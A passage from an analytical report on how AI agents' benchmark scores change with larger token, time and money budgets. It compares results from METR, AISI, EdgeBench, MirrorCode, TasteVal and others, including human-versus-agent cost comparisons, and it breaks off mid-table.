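The method requires models to fail some tasks. The cap produces those failures, but many of them are failures to finish within 2.5 million tokens. A horizon measured this way therefore depends on how efficiently a model uses tokens as well as how capable it is. Adding longer tasks would avoid the problem, but timing people on them is slow and expensive.

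METR took that route in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A higher cap might not help much with either task, because the agent has no automatic way to check whether further work has improved its answer.

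## Where extra tokens raise scores and where they do not

A higher token cap helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues measured this by comparing scores at the usual testing cap with scores at their own, larger caps.

### Gains by benchmark

The table gives the average gain for six models. The figure after each ± shows how much the models differed from one another.

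| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
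| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Judging by the gains alone, extra tokens help on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam and do almost nothing on the other three. But the budget for HealthBench grew 625-fold, while the one for Terminal-Bench grew by only 37%. The last column adjusts for this:

gain per tenfold increase = gain / log₁₀(larger budget / usual budget)

On this measure, Terminal-Bench resembles FrontierMath. Its small gain comes from a small increase in budget, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. The figure of 9.2 is rough because it is scaled up from a gain of 1.3 points, but it is far above the 0.1 for HealthBench, where every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

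In the two cases where the average gain is large, the variation between models is almost as large as the average, so some models probably gained very little and others 20 points or more. On FrontierMath, part of this variation is between model generations. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. The average gain of 11.7 points therefore describes few of the six models well.

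FrontierMath is also the smallest sample. Each of its 12 tasks is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training. Some of the problems may be faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 12, 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. At that rate, about five of the 12 would have had an error, though not every error changes the answer. A wrong reference answer makes correct solutions count as failures at any budget, which would hide some of the benefit of extra tokens.

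### Why AISI's blog reports much larger gains

In its own summary of this research, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, whereas the table shows gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on these benchmarks.

The 25% seems to be a relative gain, which would explain part of the difference. The blog also reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam for budgets up to 5 million tokens. This can't be 22 percentage points, because scores rose only 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. The models averaged 41.7% at the cap, so a relative gain of 22% would be about 7.5 points, which fits within that rise. If the 25% gain on the software benchmarks is also relative, it is about 13 points.

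The rest of the difference comes from the starting point, which is 1 million tokens in the blog and 7.3 or 16 million in the paper. If both software benchmarks gained about 13 points between 1 and 10 million tokens, SWE-Bench Pro scores rise steeply and then flatten, while Terminal-Bench gains slow only a little. The two reports would then cover different parts of the same curves.

The fairer starting point depends on what testers normally do, which isn't clear for software tasks. Public leaderboards limit Terminal-Bench by time and SWE-Bench Pro by number of turns, so McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert these limits to tokens. They got ranges of 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and measured gains from the top of each range. On Terminal-Bench, the top corresponds to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit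 is 15 minutes. A starting point near 1 million tokens is therefore closer to normal practice for most Terminal-Bench tasks, and the 1.3-point gain measured from 7.3 million understates what a larger budget would add to a typical published score.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, because it solves the same tasks more often, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these three kinds of improvement, which they call reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs that solve a task within reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve such a task.

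For each benchmark, they fitted the equation

outcome = α + β₁ × generation + β₂ × ease + β₃ × generation × ease

Generation is the release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are 1 apart. Ease is the typical success rate of the models on the task. Both are measured relative to their averages, so β₁ is the difference between the oldest and newest model on a task of average difficulty. The table gives β₁, with the efficiency figures converted from logarithms to percentages. "Hacking challenges" are AISI's 71 short cyber tasks, on which it tested ten models.

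| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | 32% fewer (not significant) |
| Hacking challenges | +48.8 | +21.8 | 75% fewer |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +24.8 | +14.6 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | 7% more (not significant) |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | +0.9 (not significant) | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | 19% fewer |

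Models improved greatly in all three ways on the hacking challenges. On HealthBench, they mostly became more efficient, with newer models reaching about the same quality with half the tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the oldest model could already solve most of the problems the newest could, and newer models mainly improved by solving them more consistently.

On three benchmarks, the gains in reach were significantly larger for harder tasks. For the hacking challenges, β₃ is −0.760, so the estimated gain in reach is about 72 points (48.8 + 0.3 × 76.0) on a task that the other models solve 30 percentage points less often than average. The estimate falls to 26 points on a task they solve 30 points more often than average.

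The efficiency figures could understate the token savings, because newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. To check this, the team repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. The saving fell from 75% to 60% on the hacking challenges and rose from 33% to 39% on Terminal-Bench, but the overall pattern stayed the same. FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few to analyse.

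How much a fixed token budget lowers a model's score therefore depends on the benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, this scaffold scores almost as high with 16 million tokens as with 30 million. On FrontierMath, a limit of 1 million tokens lowers the scores of the newer models more than those of the two that levelled off early.

The evidence that newer models gain more from each extra token is also uneven. Six models form 15 pairs of an older and a newer model. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 pairs. The count was 9 on SWE-Bench Pro, 8 on Humanity's Last Exam and 7 on HealthBench. Chance alone would give 7 or 8. Brown's third premise, that stronger models benefit more from long runs, therefore has good support for mathematics and command-line work and even better support for hacking, but very little for the other three benchmarks.

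### Tasks that get worse

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, which the averages also hide. Some of these reversals may be luck. If two models each have an 80% chance of solving a task and each attempts it five times, the newer one will solve it less often than the older one 34% of the time. The share across a whole suite would be lower, because tasks that both models always solve, or never solve, don't produce such reversals. Telling real declines from luck takes many more than five runs per task.

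Results are similarly mixed when the same model gets more computation. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that write scientific code in a single pass with the same models working as agents. The comparison covers 102 combinations of model and task, with five trials of each, and uses two scaffolds.

| Change from single pass to agent | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
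| Newly solved | 10 | 9 |
| Solved more reliably | 31 | 22 |
| Solved less reliably | 11 | 13 |
| No longer solved | 1 | 5 |

Working as an agent mainly made these models more reliable on tasks they could already solve in one pass, and helped much less with tasks they couldn't. Token and time limits may explain some of the losses with OpenHands, since 83 of its 510 trials ended at one, compared with 9 for SimpleAgent. Luck probably explains others, since each combination had only five trials.

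### When more reasoning doesn't help

Several studies have found that extra reasoning does not improve accuracy or even lowers it. They mostly vary how long a model thinks before it answers or takes its next step. McFadyen and colleagues instead capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call and varied the token budget for the whole run. They chose that cap because earlier work had reported that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks there. Scores on the same benchmark still rose by 11.9 points with a larger total budget. Thinking longer about one answer and making further attempts use tokens differently, so one can raise a benchmark score when the other does not.

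The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is the broadest of these studies, covering 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. It includes 36 comparisons of high reasoning effort with low effort or none, each using the same model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of the 36, accuracy was equal or lower at high effort. The abstract overstates this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", because the 21 include ties.

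If effort had no effect and there were no ties, about 18 of the 36 comparisons would favour high effort, give or take 3. In fact 15 did, which is weak evidence that high effort did harm but good evidence that it didn't reliably help. The "high" setting was also modest. For the Claude models it meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, a quarter of what McFadyen's team allowed per call. All four models date from 2025.

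The type of task doesn't fully explain where high effort raised scores. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research by running its code, high effort raised the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini in both scaffolds but didn't raise Claude Opus 4.1's in either. On airline customer service, it didn't raise scores in any of the three comparisons.

Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on tasks designed to produce this effect. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. They inserted up to five irrelevant statements, for example about probabilities, between the description and the question. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with longer reasoning. In its written reasoning, it considered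 the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. When the distractions were pieces of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80% with longer reasoning, while OpenAI's o3 became more accurate.

The study varied the length of reasoning in two ways, which sometimes gave opposite results. The first was to ask the model for more or less reasoning, up to 4,096 tokens. The second was to collect five answers to each question, without mentioning length, and compare the shorter answers with the longer ones. On logic puzzles, several models did better when asked to think longer, but for most models the longer of the five answers were less accurate. A model that has taken a wrong turn may write more while it tries to recover, so the length of an answer can result from a mistake rather than cause it. Asking for more reasoning is therefore the better test of what a larger token budget does.

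These tasks show that extra reasoning can lower scores, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. The models are more than a year old, and their token budgets were much smaller than those of current agents.

Extra tokens may also help less late in a long agent run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the average accuracy of a single step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. Later steps may be harder. But if an early mistake spoils the rest of a run, it is better to use the extra tokens on a new run than to continue the old one.

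### Easy questions about pictures

Extra reasoning can also be of little help on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

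A likely reason is that the model reasons from what it has already taken from the image. If it missed a mug, it can recount the objects in its own description many times and get the same wrong total. A tool for enlarging parts of the image might make extra steps more useful, because each step could add new information.

The exam also shows that models can be unreliable on kinds of questions they are able to solve. Its questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models always got at least one success per family, but they succeeded consistently in only 85.8% of families on average. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each of four questions right and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. Occasional slips could therefore explain most of the drop. The average score understates how much those slips matter to a user who needs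 every answer to be right.

### Money for experiments

On some benchmarks, an agent can spend its budget on more than its own tokens. FrontierML, which Induction Labs published in October 2026, has 21 long machine-learning tasks. Each agent gets 12 hours on a basic computer and $10, $50 or $200 to buy computing power and data. In 28% of runs, agents trained a model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one.

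EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) gives results for two models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with a budget of $10, 52.4 with $50 and 58.8 with $200. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget was 10.0 points between $10 and $50 and 10.6 between $50 and $200, with no sign of a plateau. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, rose from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200, or about 3 points per tenfold increase. The gap between the two models grew from 20 points to 29.

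The gap between these two models also widens as spending rises, so a tester with $10 per task would understate the stronger model's lead by a third. Both models with published figures benefited from more money, although the headline implies that some models didn't. The results are weak evidence about the effect of tokens alone, because a larger budget pays for bigger experiments as well as more thinking.

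### Does self-checking explain the pattern?

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues suggest more broadly that extra tokens help only on benchmarks where the model can use them productively, such as by searching, revising, using tools or checking.

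Extra tokens seem to raise scores when a model can test its work. Scores keep rising on Terminal-Bench and the hacking challenges, where agents can run their work, and on FrontierMath, where they can at least test calculations. Scores stay flat on HealthBench, where a model giving medical advice has nothing to run.

The experiments with oracle feedback, which tells the model whether each answer is correct, allow a stricter test. If a lack of checking limits the model, this feedback should increase the gain from a larger budget. It should make little difference where the agent can already check its answers.

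| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| HealthBench | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Results on four of the five benchmarks roughly match the prediction. Feedback changed little on the three where agents had tools, but it almost doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools. Scores on the exam still rose by 8.3 points without feedback or tools, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on an outside check. A model can often test an answer by reasoning, for example by putting a solution back into the equation.

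On HealthBench, the larger budget added only half a point, even though the model learned after every submission how many of the possible points it had scored. Part of the reason may be that a total score doesn't show what was missing from the answer. McFadyen's team adds that the models may lack the medical knowledge, the grader may be too crude to register improvements, or the scaffold may be poorly suited to the task.

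Extra tokens may also raise scores only when the model keeps working on the problem. On HealthBench, every run without feedback stopped before using up its 10 million tokens because the model kept giving equivalent answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of runs without feedback ended this way, even though the agents could run code. An agent has little reason to continue once its program passes its own tests, but those tests may miss the fault that the benchmark's hidden tests find. Terminal-Bench had by far the most runs that exhausted their budget, and scores there were still rising for every model.

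The formula for repeated runs separates these conditions once it includes a factor for recognizing a right answer. Let *p* be the chance that a new attempt is right, *k* the number of different attempts the agent makes, and *q* the chance that it recognizes a right answer and keeps it. If the attempts are independent,

chance of a right final answer ≈ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × q

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt is right, is 10%, then 20 attempts include a right answer 88% of the time. An agent that recognizes the right answer nine times in ten will be right 79% of the time, while one that recognizes it twice in ten will be right only 18% of the time. If *p* is 0.1%, the 20 attempts include a right answer only 2% of the time, so even a perfect check can't help much.

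Checking raises *q*, and it can raise *k* by showing the agent that it isn't finished, but it has little effect on *p*. The AISI curves count the best answer so far, so they don't depend directly on *q*. A flat curve on HealthBench therefore means that better answers stopped appearing, either because the models couldn't produce any or because they stopped making new attempts. It can't be due to models failing to recognize their best answers.

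The other cases mostly fit this version. A model that has misread a picture has a low *p*, and rereading its own description doesn't raise *p*. In the distraction experiments, *p* is close to 1 at the start, so further reasoning can only replace a right answer with a wrong one. Gema and colleagues also had models predict students' grades, and longer reasoning drew some of them towards plausible but misleading features. Including a few solved examples largely corrected this, perhaps because the models could check their rules against known answers. On FrontierML, an agent can train a model, test that model on data the agent has set aside, and try again with the money left.

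Records of agents' runs also suggest that checking helps, though less directly. On three benchmarks, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that agents that explicitly verified their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, and those that corrected a mistake during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. But better models may both check more and succeed more, and an agent stuck on a hard task may never have a result to check. A more direct test would give one agent the same programming tasks with and without permission to run its code, at several budgets. If self-checking is the main reason larger budgets raise scores, the gap between the two curves should widen as the budget grows.

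## Runs of hours and days, and comparison with people

Agents that can check their own work seem to gain most from a larger budget, but most tests end too early to show how long the gains continue. A few recent benchmarks let agents work for days. Some also measure what people achieve on the same problems, so their performance curve can be compared with the agents'.

### Twelve to 72 hours on EdgeBench

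ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, built *EdgeBench* to measure how agents improve during a run. Its 134 tasks range from scientific data analysis and software engineering to formal proofs and games, and the recorded human effort averages 57 hours per task. An agent can run its own tests without limit. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which grades it against hidden cases and returns a score or comments.

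In the main experiment, five models each made three 12-hour runs at every task, about 24,000 hours in total. Longer runs and side experiments brought this to roughly 38,000 hours. The table gives average scores out of 100, counting each run's best result so far. The last two columns each cover one doubling of the running time.

| Model | Score at 2 hours | Score at 12 hours | Gain from 2 to 4 hours | Gain from 6 to 12 hours |
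|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

All five models were still improving after 12 hours. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained at a rate of 6.6 points per tenfold increase in time over the last doubling of running time, well above the 1 point that AISI treats as weak growth. The models ranked in the same order at every checkpoint, so a two-hour test would have given the same ranking as the 12-hour one, but not the same gaps in score. The gap between the first and last model grew from 15.7 points at two hours to 20.3 at 12, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 shrank from 3.7 to 1.9.

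Averaged over all tasks, each model's curve closely follows a log-sigmoid, which is S-shaped on a logarithmic time axis:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here *t* is the running time, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of S_max, and β sets how steep the curve is in the middle. METR uses the same curve for time horizons, but there it falls with human time instead of rising with running time. With invented values of 60 for S_max, 2 hours for t_mid and 1 for β, the score is 30 after 2 hours, 40 after 4, 48 after 8 and 53 after 16, so each of these doublings adds less than the one before.

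The formula explains at least 99.7% of the variation in each 12-hour curve. It fits nearly as well on 28-hour runs of 80 tasks and 72-hour runs of 18 tasks, though the longest test included only two models. A close fit is partly expected, because an average of best-so-far scores can only rise, and does so smoothly. ByteDance Seed also tried three other S-shaped formulas, which had typical errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line on a logarithmic axis, like the one in OpenAI's o1 chart, had an error of 0.72 points. The results therefore support a curve that bends, but give little reason to prefer one S-shaped formula over another.

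Forecasting is a harder test, and it is relevant to Brown's idea of projecting a curve beyond the largest budget tested. Using only the first 6.5 hours, the formula predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error below 1 point for every model. But Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between 6 and 12 hours, so an error of 1 point would be nearly a third of that gain. The forecast also less than doubles the running time, so it offers little support for projecting from a day to a month.

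### Why scores might follow this curve

*EdgeBench* also offers an explanation for the formula. It treats a task as a network of parts, each worth some of the score. Solving one part makes connected parts easier, as when a working file reader lets an agent test the calculation that depends on it. New parts therefore fall at a rate that depends on the number of links between solved and unsolved ones. If the links are spread evenly and *x* is the share of the attainable score obtained so far, then

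dx/du = β × x × (1 − x)

where *u* is a measure of time. Progress is slow at the start, when there is little to build on, and slow again near the end, when little remains.

The second step is to replace *u* with the logarithm of the running time. The argument is that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount an agent has to search, so equal steps forward take ever longer stretches of time. Solving the equation then gives

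log(x / (1 − x)) = β × log(t / t_mid)

which rearranges to the log-sigmoid once *x* is multiplied by S_max. Every doubling of the running time multiplies the ratio of solved to unsolved score by 2^β.

Both steps are assumptions about the tasks, and the good fit doesn't confirm them, since other formulas fit almost as well. *EdgeBench* lists cases where the law should fail, such as tasks with a bottleneck that blocks all later progress, or a benchmark whose tasks have very different midpoints. The fitted S_max is a ceiling only for the range of times measured, and a new scaffold or a much longer run could exceed it.

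### What a smooth average hides

The curves for individual tasks look quite different from the average curve. Some rise steadily, while others stay flat for hours and then jump. The fit keeps improving as more tasks are averaged.

The average could follow the formula exactly even if no task improved gradually. Suppose the score on each task stays at zero until the agent has one decisive idea, then jumps to its final value. If the jump times are spread out in the right way, the share of tasks that have jumped by time *t* is 1 / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β), and the average is a log-sigmoid. We therefore can't tell from a smooth benchmark curve whether agents accumulate small gains or wait for rare breakthroughs.

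The difference matters when deciding whether to stop a run. With the invented values above, a third of the tasks that will eventually jump have not done so after 4 hours, and 40% of those will jump in the next 4 hours. An agent that has made no visible progress in 4 hours may therefore still be worth running, but nobody could tell that from its flat curve alone.

One of the benchmark's tasks was to reproduce the signal analysis from the first detection of gravitational waves. GPT-5.5 submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of the submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points. Between the fourth and fifth hours, the agent identified its estimate of the source's motion as its main weakness and raised its score on that component from 64 to 89. That component counts for 30% of the total score, so the improvement added about 7 of the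 24 points gained in the run.

### Continuing a run or starting again

A best-so-far curve could also rise because a longer run includes more lucky attempts. To test this, ByteDance Seed ran Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six fresh 2-hour runs, keeping the best result. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the six restarts scored 36.1. On these tasks, restarting gave less than half the improvement that continuing did in hours 3 to 12.

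*EdgeBench* attributes the 6.9-point difference to learning from experience. Part of it may instead come from the continuous run keeping its code and data, which each restart has to rebuild. The July 8 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models learn from their mistakes in a benchmark where they repeatedly play the board game Earthborne Rangers. Players there can presumably carry mostly lessons from one game to the next. The two results are compatible if agents are good at building on their earlier work but poor at drawing general lessons from it.

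An agent's score can also depend on how much text fits in its context. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after 2 hours with room for 1 million tokens instead of 200,000, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. A plateau in a long run may therefore depend on how much of the run the agent can still read.

Newer models improve their results more in the same amount of time. ByteDance Seed picked 18 tasks on which models made similar first attempts and measured the gain over the next 2 hours. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The trend across the leading models is a doubling roughly every three months. Later models didn't consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions improved on the best result so far.

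Several agents can also share one task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compares a single agent with small organizations of agents in 784 runs on 49 EdgeBench tasks. The single agent led at first, but the organizations with two or four hired agents overtook it after about 24 minutes. After 12 hours they scored 0.192 and 0.198, compared with 0.185 for the single agent. These final differences are small, so the time of the crossing is approximate. Hired agents also use tokens, so the single agent might keep its lead for longer if scores were plotted against tokens or dollars instead of time.

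### Rebuilding whole programs

Software benchmarks now have the largest budgets of any public benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, an agent can run a program but can't see its source code. It must write a new program with identical output. The 25 target programs include data tools, interpreters and encryption software. A solution must pass every test, including the roughly one third that the agent never sees. The original study allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt for all but the largest programs, with no time limit. Epoch says many coding benchmarks spend only $1 to $10 on tasks that would take a person weeks.

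Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $150 an hour and 40 hours a week, that labour would cost $12,000 to $102,000, so the agent was about 50 to 400 times cheaper. However, the best versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, so they strictly count as unsolved. The agents may also have seen the original code in training. Epoch screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they didn't seem to have memorized and failed to rebuild others that they did seem to have memorized.

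One attempt at a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only 7 days, so the same run would now hit the time limit. Raising the token limit tenfold lets a fast model do more work, but it may make no difference to a slow model that runs out of time first.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the benchmark and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Scores like this show what agents can finish with a very large budget. Plotting a performance curve would also require the share of programs finished at each smaller budget.

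Long runs can vary widely in how many tokens they use. Desai's talk *SWE-Marathon* describes a benchmark of 20 software projects, on which the best solution rate at the time was 26%. The average attempt took 31 million tokens, and the longest took 877 million. A cap of 100 million tokens would be more than three times the average, but it would have stopped the longest run after about a ninth of its tokens.

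### One Erdős problem at many budgets

After checking the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. Because the resulting curve covers only one task, its height is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Such a curve shows whether a famous result was a fluke and what it would cost to repeat, which can't be determined from a report of a single success. In a hypothetical case, if a $1,000 attempt succeeds 2% of the time, a proof costs $50,000 on average. If a longer $10,000 attempt succeeds 40% of the time, the average falls to $25,000, so the longer attempts are cheaper per proof.

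OpenAI chose this problem because a model had already solved it, though, so the curve is weak evidence about how models would do on other open problems. Epoch AI ran five AI systems on a set of Erdős problems with a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four solved none. Epoch cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", which leaves outsiders without a success rate. Epoch's test provides one, but only at a single budget, which is below even Brown's low guess of $1,000 for the unit-distance problem. The scores might therefore have been much higher with more money.

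Announced successes in AI research are also hard to compare with human work. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent found ways to speed up the training of nanochat, a small language model. This is good evidence that agents can improve real training code. To compare the agent with a researcher, we would also need to know what people achieve from the same starting point on the same budget.

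### The expenditure horizon

RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from November 2024, was an early attempt to compare AI agents with people. Agents scored higher when both had two hours, and people scored higher when both had longer. The models tested are now two years old, but the pattern suggested a way to summarize the two performance curves in one number.

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the spending level at which a human's result on a task catches up with an agent's. Let A(x) be the improvement an agent achieves for *x* dollars, and let H(x) be what people achieve for the same money. The horizon is the *x* at which

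A(x) = H(x)

with the agent ahead below that point and people ahead above it. Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, and an agent finds 1% for its first $500 and then nothing more. People catch up at $2,500, which is the horizon. The most money the agent can save anyone is $2,000, because the same 1% would have cost $2,500 in human labour.

METR estimated how much human work it takes to improve the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since 2024, contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to under 2. Two of them told METR that six of their records, which together improved the time by 9.8%, had taken about 142 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the hours from the code changes. After correction against these interviews, the estimates suggested about 16 hours per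 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Six models then started from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run lasted up to five days and cost METR up to $10,000. METR's scaffold pushed the agents to continue because they often stop early. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The agents had constant access to 32 GPUs, which METR thinks they used wastefully.

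The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a gain of about 1%. Cheaper experiments would not have lengthened these horizons much, because the agents were limited by how much improvement they found. If Opus 4.8 had found its whole 1.5% at no cost, people would still have caught up at $3,750, at $2,500 for each 1%.

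The result depends heavily on the human side of the comparison, which is the less certain of the two:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and the order of the two models reverses at the lowest cost. The $14,400 is also more than the planned $10,000 per run. METR considers the dollar amounts less reliable than the order of the models, and suspects that it has underestimated the human effort. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over a year on background thinking and conversations, which the $2,500 does not include.

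### Gains that disappeared on retesting

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to be making progress during their runs, as their best-so-far curves rose. But when METR reran the models' final programs, neither program was faster than the starting point.

The cause was noise. The same program takes a slightly different time to reach the standard on each run, so an agent that tests many versions and keeps the fastest will tend to keep one that got a lucky run. Suppose the measured time varies with a standard deviation of 0.3%. The best of 100 equally fast versions will then look about 0.75% faster than the average, because the lowest of 100 normally distributed values is typically 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. At $2,500 per 1%, an agent that had found no real improvement would have an expenditure horizon of almost $1,900.

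The illusory gain grows as more versions are tested, so the curve keeps rising with the budget, as it would with real progress. METR removed most of this error by running every version reported as an improvement at least 40 more times. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still showed gains after this check. EdgeBench's curves could contain some of the same error on any task where the judge's score varies between gradings.

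In a second check, the speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two models' ideas good enough to adopt, but these accounted for only 60% of the speed-up for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. He especially liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by timing the steps of its own runs. He rejected tricks that depended on the exact target, such as stopping as soon as the model happened to meet it. He said most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for training other models.

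### Experts and agents with the same experiments

Three months later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported a comparison much more favourable to agents. *TasteVal* is meant to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it programs. The tested model acts as a "Researcher" that describes experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, the same for every model, writes the code and runs it on a single GPU. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total.

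Twenty-four experts did the same job under the same limits, with at least two on each of the eight tasks. Each model's average over six runs is compared with the best human attempt at the task, which is a somewhat higher standard for the models than a typical expert's result would be.

The main result is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

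for the same score. Two runs rarely end level, so the calculation uses the final score of the weaker one. If an expert ends at some score after 40 hours and a model passes that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The wide interval comes mostly from differences between the eight tasks.

The agents kept finding improvements late in their runs, and newer ones did so more often. 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. TasteVal also guards against the noise that misled METR's weaker agents. The Researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final result comes from another set that it never sees, so luck on the first mostly doesn't carry over. People were still better at recognizing noise. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied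 between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

### Why the two studies differ

Newer models explain part of the difference between METR's modest result and TasteVal's stronger one. But Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's study, also had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal (interval 0.45 to 1.78), close to the best experts. In METR's study it found the equivalent of one or two human contributions, so the studies' designs must also explain part of the difference.

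| | METR's NanoGPT study | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A program that people had improved for two years | New tasks with a weak first solution |
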